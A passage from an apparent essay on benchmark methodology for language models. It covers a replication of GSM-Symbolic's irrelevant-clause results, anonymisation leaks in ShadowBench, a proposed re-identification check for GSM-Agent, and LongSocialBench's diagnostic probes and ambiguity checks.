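*GSM-Symbolic* also reported much larger drops, of up to 65%, from adding a clause that was supposed to leave the answer unchanged. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of this experiment in March 2026. The original clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable.

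With all these clauses included, the drop was almost the same as in the original paper. But many of the clauses could reasonably affect the answer. In one, a review had changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers. A model that adjusted the player's total would be marked wrong, even though its reading was sensible.

GPT-5.5 then checked every clause and kept only the 117 it judged truly irrelevant. On those questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original effect, but weaker evidence that no effect remains, because 117 questions are too few to detect a small drop. Ambiguity was also difficult to judge. A second model, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two agreed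 only weakly.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* describes another 2026 experiment that also added irrelevant context to the same 100 GSM8K problems. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o mini collapsed.

The same kind of ambiguity could affect GSM-Agent. If the April document says "last spring", a model that doesn't make the unwarranted assumption that this means April will get the answer wrong. The oracle drop would measure the effect of such cases but not reveal the cause, so someone has to read the rewritten documents for the problems that models fail only after the rewrite.

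### Checking for clues to identity

Researchers who anonymise medical or legal texts distinguish direct from indirect identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a full name or patient number, points to one person by itself. Indirect identifiers, such as age, job and home town, may each fit many people but together fit only one. Removing every name therefore does not guarantee that a text is anonymous. A re-identification check tests whether someone can still work out who the text describes.

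ShadowBench shows how many rounds of repair this can take. Maharjan and Liu gave models a description of an unnamed person or company and asked which of several other facts was about the same one. They had to revise the benchmark twice:

| Version | What they changed | Clues that prompted the next change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removed names | Words such as "he" and "her" ruled out some of the options |
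| 2 | Replaced pronouns with "the subject" and chose wrong options about people born within 25 years of the right one | Terms such as "Best Actress" and "WTA", the women's tennis association, still revealed gender |
| 3 | Chose wrong options about people of the same gender | |

Version 2 limited the age gap because dates in the options could reveal which generation a person belonged to. These clues helped a lot because the model had only a few options to choose from. They matter much less in GSM-Agent, but finding a leak, fixing it and testing again would work equally well there.

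Removing such clues does not stop a model from working out a famous name. When Maharjan and Liu let models write out their reasoning, some first identified the hidden person and then answered as if the question had included the name. In their tests, models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something, still wrote out the hidden name in more than 74% of cases when it belonged to a well-known person or thing.

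#### A check for GSM-Agent

A model can't identify an invented shopper from general knowledge, so the main risk in GSM-Agent is that a document still contains a detail that links it to the question or to the other documents in the problem. A check for such links could have three stages.

1. **Search for the original names.** A program looks for each removed name in the text and in anything else that the agent's tools can search. If software misses 9% of mentions independently, a document with three mentions has about a 25% chance of keeping at least one.
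2. **Look for aliases.** Sheikhi and colleagues give the example of "RDJ" for the actor Robert Downey Jr., which they say rule-based software often misses. A language model can look for such variants, but a person should check a sample of its work.
3. **Match documents to questions.** A model receives one rewritten document without its metadata and, say, ten questions, and has to choose the question it belongs to. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

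A high score in the third stage does not always mean that the anonymisation failed. A model that matches a document about clips to a question about clips is using the kind of clue the benchmark intends agents to use, but if it relies on a surname or an order number, the tester has found another shortcut. The tester should ask the model which words it used, remove them and check whether it can still make the match.

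The tester should also check each problem for details that all its documents share, such as a shop's name.

### Reporting the checks with the scores

*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to publish checks of this kind. The benchmark has 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 online discussions with a median length of about 73,000 tokens. In a typical question, the model must find where the longest chain of replies first turns from one argument to another.

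Alongside the main test, they included five probes that change or withhold part of what the model normally receives. Most of them have a useful counterpart in GSM-Agent:

| Probe | What the model receives | What the probe can reveal | Counterpart in GSM-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | The four possible answers | Whether the wording of the options gives away the answer | None, because the agent has to supply a number |
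| Question only | The question | Whether the model can answer without the discussion | The question without a search tool |
| Title and first post | The start of the discussion, without replies | Whether most of the discussion is unnecessary | The documents that a name search finds |
| Shuffled thread | All the comments in random order | Whether the order of the comments matters | None, because the documents have no fixed order |
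| Open answer | The discussion and question without options | Whether the model depends on the options | The standard test |

Liu and colleagues also gave models only the part of the discussion that contained the evidence. This raised average accuracy across 18 models from 43.9% to 55.0%, compared with 72.4% for people who read the full discussions. Finding the right passage was therefore part of the difficulty, but models still misinterpreted many passages that were given to them directly.

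They checked for ambiguity by having a second person answer each question independently, using only the information a model would receive. This person chose the intended answer for 91.37% of 1,553 draft questions. A third person reviewed the disagreements, and the team removed 91 questions they could not resolve. GSM-Agent's solvability filter uses a language model for a similar check, but a person would be more likely to notice that an answer depends on an unsupported guess.

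For GSM-Agent, the equivalent report would give each model's accuracy without a search tool, with only the documents from a name search, with the full search tool, and in the oracle setting. Publishing the last three accuracies for both the original and the rewritten documents would let readers calculate the blocking effect.
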